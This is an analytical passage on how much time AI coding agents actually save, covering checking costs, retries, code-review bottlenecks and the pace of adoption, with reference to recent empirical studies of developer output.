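The time it takes to check an agent's work can matter more than its time horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a success curve with a slope of 1. If checking always takes an eighth of the task's length, delegation saves time on tasks of up to 56 hours. If it takes five-eighths, the limit is just under 5 hours. Agents are therefore useful for much longer tasks when tests or a proof checker can verify the result quickly. On OpenAI's internal tasks of four to eight hours, agents succeeded unaided 35% of the time in October. At that rate, delegating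 a six-hour task saves a researcher time only if checking takes less than about two hours.

METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers take, so an employee who knows the project might finish an "8-hour" task in 2 hours. If an AI had a 50% chance of succeeding at that task, delegating it would save the employee time only if checking the AI's work took less than 1 hour.

Asking the agent to try again saves little time if it tends to fail on the same tasks each time. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success and took 1 hour to check, a second attempt before redoing the task by hand would lower the average time per task from 5 hours to 3.5. But if the agent always fails on a third of tasks and always succeeds on another third, as GPT-5 did near its horizon, and succeeds half the time on the rest, a second attempt works only one time in six and lowers the average by just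 10 minutes.

The example assumes that people must redo failed work from scratch, which may be too pessimistic. If they could repair each failure in 4 hours, the average would fall from 5 hours to 3. The example is also too optimistic, because it assumes that checks catch every failure. If reviewers miss a fifth of the failures, one task in ten goes out with a fault. If people redo the other failures from scratch, the company saves an average of 3.8 hours per task, but it loses time overall if a missed fault takes more than 38 hours to fix. This assumes that its own staff would make no such mistakes.

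### More code, but not as much more software

Automating one kind of work speeds up a project only until the remaining work becomes the limit. If coding makes up 60% of the labour in a software project and agents did all of it without human help, the same people could finish at most 2.5 times as many projects. They would finish fewer if the programmers couldn't do the remaining work, such as talking to customers.

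In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for others to review changes and add them to a project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

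| Output | Autocomplete tools | Agents supervised by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

When Demirer and colleagues combined these tools with agents that work unsupervised, commits rose by 180%, projects by about 50% and releases by 30%. Some of the rise may be because developers adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Commits also rose by 23% after developers adopted Docker, which isn't an AI tool, although Docker itself may have made them more productive.

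Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. By their estimates, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%, and releases by about 9%, if human work at every later stage stayed the same. Agents have already done better than that because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The model is highly simplified, but it shows why better coding alone might soon stop increasing releases.

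The study can't show whether the agents themselves gained more on short tasks or long ones, because it measured output rather than task length or success rates. A release usually contains many commits, so the smaller gains in releases could mean that AI helps least with the largest units of work, the opposite of what developers claim. They could also reflect the need for people to review, test and decide what to publish.

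Software may face another bottleneck after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

### Who checks the extra code?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

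Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. After accounting for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools, and other methods give smaller estimates.

Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by moving checks to AI. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

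Developers didn't reverse changes more often, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. In terms of the checking example, the company reduced the human time per check, but we don't know how many more failures it let through.

Other evidence suggests that this company wasn't unusual. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that pull requests are outpacing human reviewers across organisations, and that developers who used AI review found it no easier to keep up. In public AI repositories, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally,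 so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

He and colleagues didn't measure how long the tasks would have taken a person. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which could be because developers delegated larger tasks, but AI also tends to write more code for the same task. Their results show that AI can greatly increase the amount of code a company merges, but not that longer horizons caused the increase.

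### How quickly can companies use what agents can do?

The company in He and colleagues' study had unusually good conditions for adoption. It did not limit spending on AI tools and encouraged staff to experiment, yet it took ten months to reach its target. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and doubled only after about nine months. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, too small to distinguish from zero. Companies with mostly old software might therefore gain much less from the same agents.

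It is unclear how much of the growing gain came from practice and how much from better models. Output rose with accumulated use in a study by He and colleagues, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of new releases. Demirer and colleagues favour better models as the explanation. Among early adopters of Anthropic's Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, while early users of an autocomplete tool whose model didn't change showed no similar rise. If practice matters most, productivity could keep rising for months after horizons stopped growing, whereas longer horizons should raise output sooner if better models matter most.

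Adoption across the wider economy is uneven. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, even though programming was one of the first uses of these models. Mertens and colleagues note that collecting the information a model needs may be costly in a real workplace or restricted by regulations. The cost of fitting AI into existing systems may especially hinder small firms.

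Together, these limits can keep time savings modest even when an agent's success rate is high. In the example with 1-hour checks, an agent that succeeds on half of 8-hour tasks saves 37.5% of the time they take. If such tasks make up 60% of a job, it saves 22.5% of the worker's time. If half of employers use it, the average saving across the occupation is about 11%.

Employers might use an 11% time saving to produce more, or to give workers more of the tasks that agents can't do, rather than to cut 11% of jobs. Mertens and colleagues point out that automation can lower or raise wages, depending on whether it takes over the expert part of a job or the routine part.

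### Sudden or gradual?

If AI success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, automation arrives as the "crashing wave" that Mertens and colleagues describe, suddenly reaching one band of task lengths after another. A flatter decline produces a "rising tide", in which AI improves gradually across a wide range of task lengths at once. The steepness of the decline also determines how long the change takes at any one length.

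Raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81, which requires the horizon to grow by a factor of 81^(1/b), where b is the slope. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months.

| Slope b | Task lengths with 90% to 10% success today | Time for one task length to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 to 120 hours | 11 months |
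| 1 | 4 to 360 hours | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 1 to 1,600 hours | 38 months |

Mertens and colleagues measured a much flatter slope for leading models, about 0.13. At that slope, the same rise would take around 11 years, even though the horizon they estimate doubles faster, every 2.7 months. Models could thus go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at software tasks like METR's within two or three years, while improving slowly on short written assignments of every length.

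If the strong form of the developers' claim is right and newer models gain most on long tasks, automation would become more gradual as curves flatten. But gradual improvement can cause sudden changes in how people work. If checking a model's work takes 65% as long as doing the task, delegation wastes time at a 60% success rate and saves time at 70%, so many workers might start delegating within a short period. The savings would be small at first and grow as success rates rose.

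How people work can also change much faster than how much they produce. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost none to about 90%, most steeply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. By April 2026, AI was writing most of the company's new code, but output per developer had only doubled.
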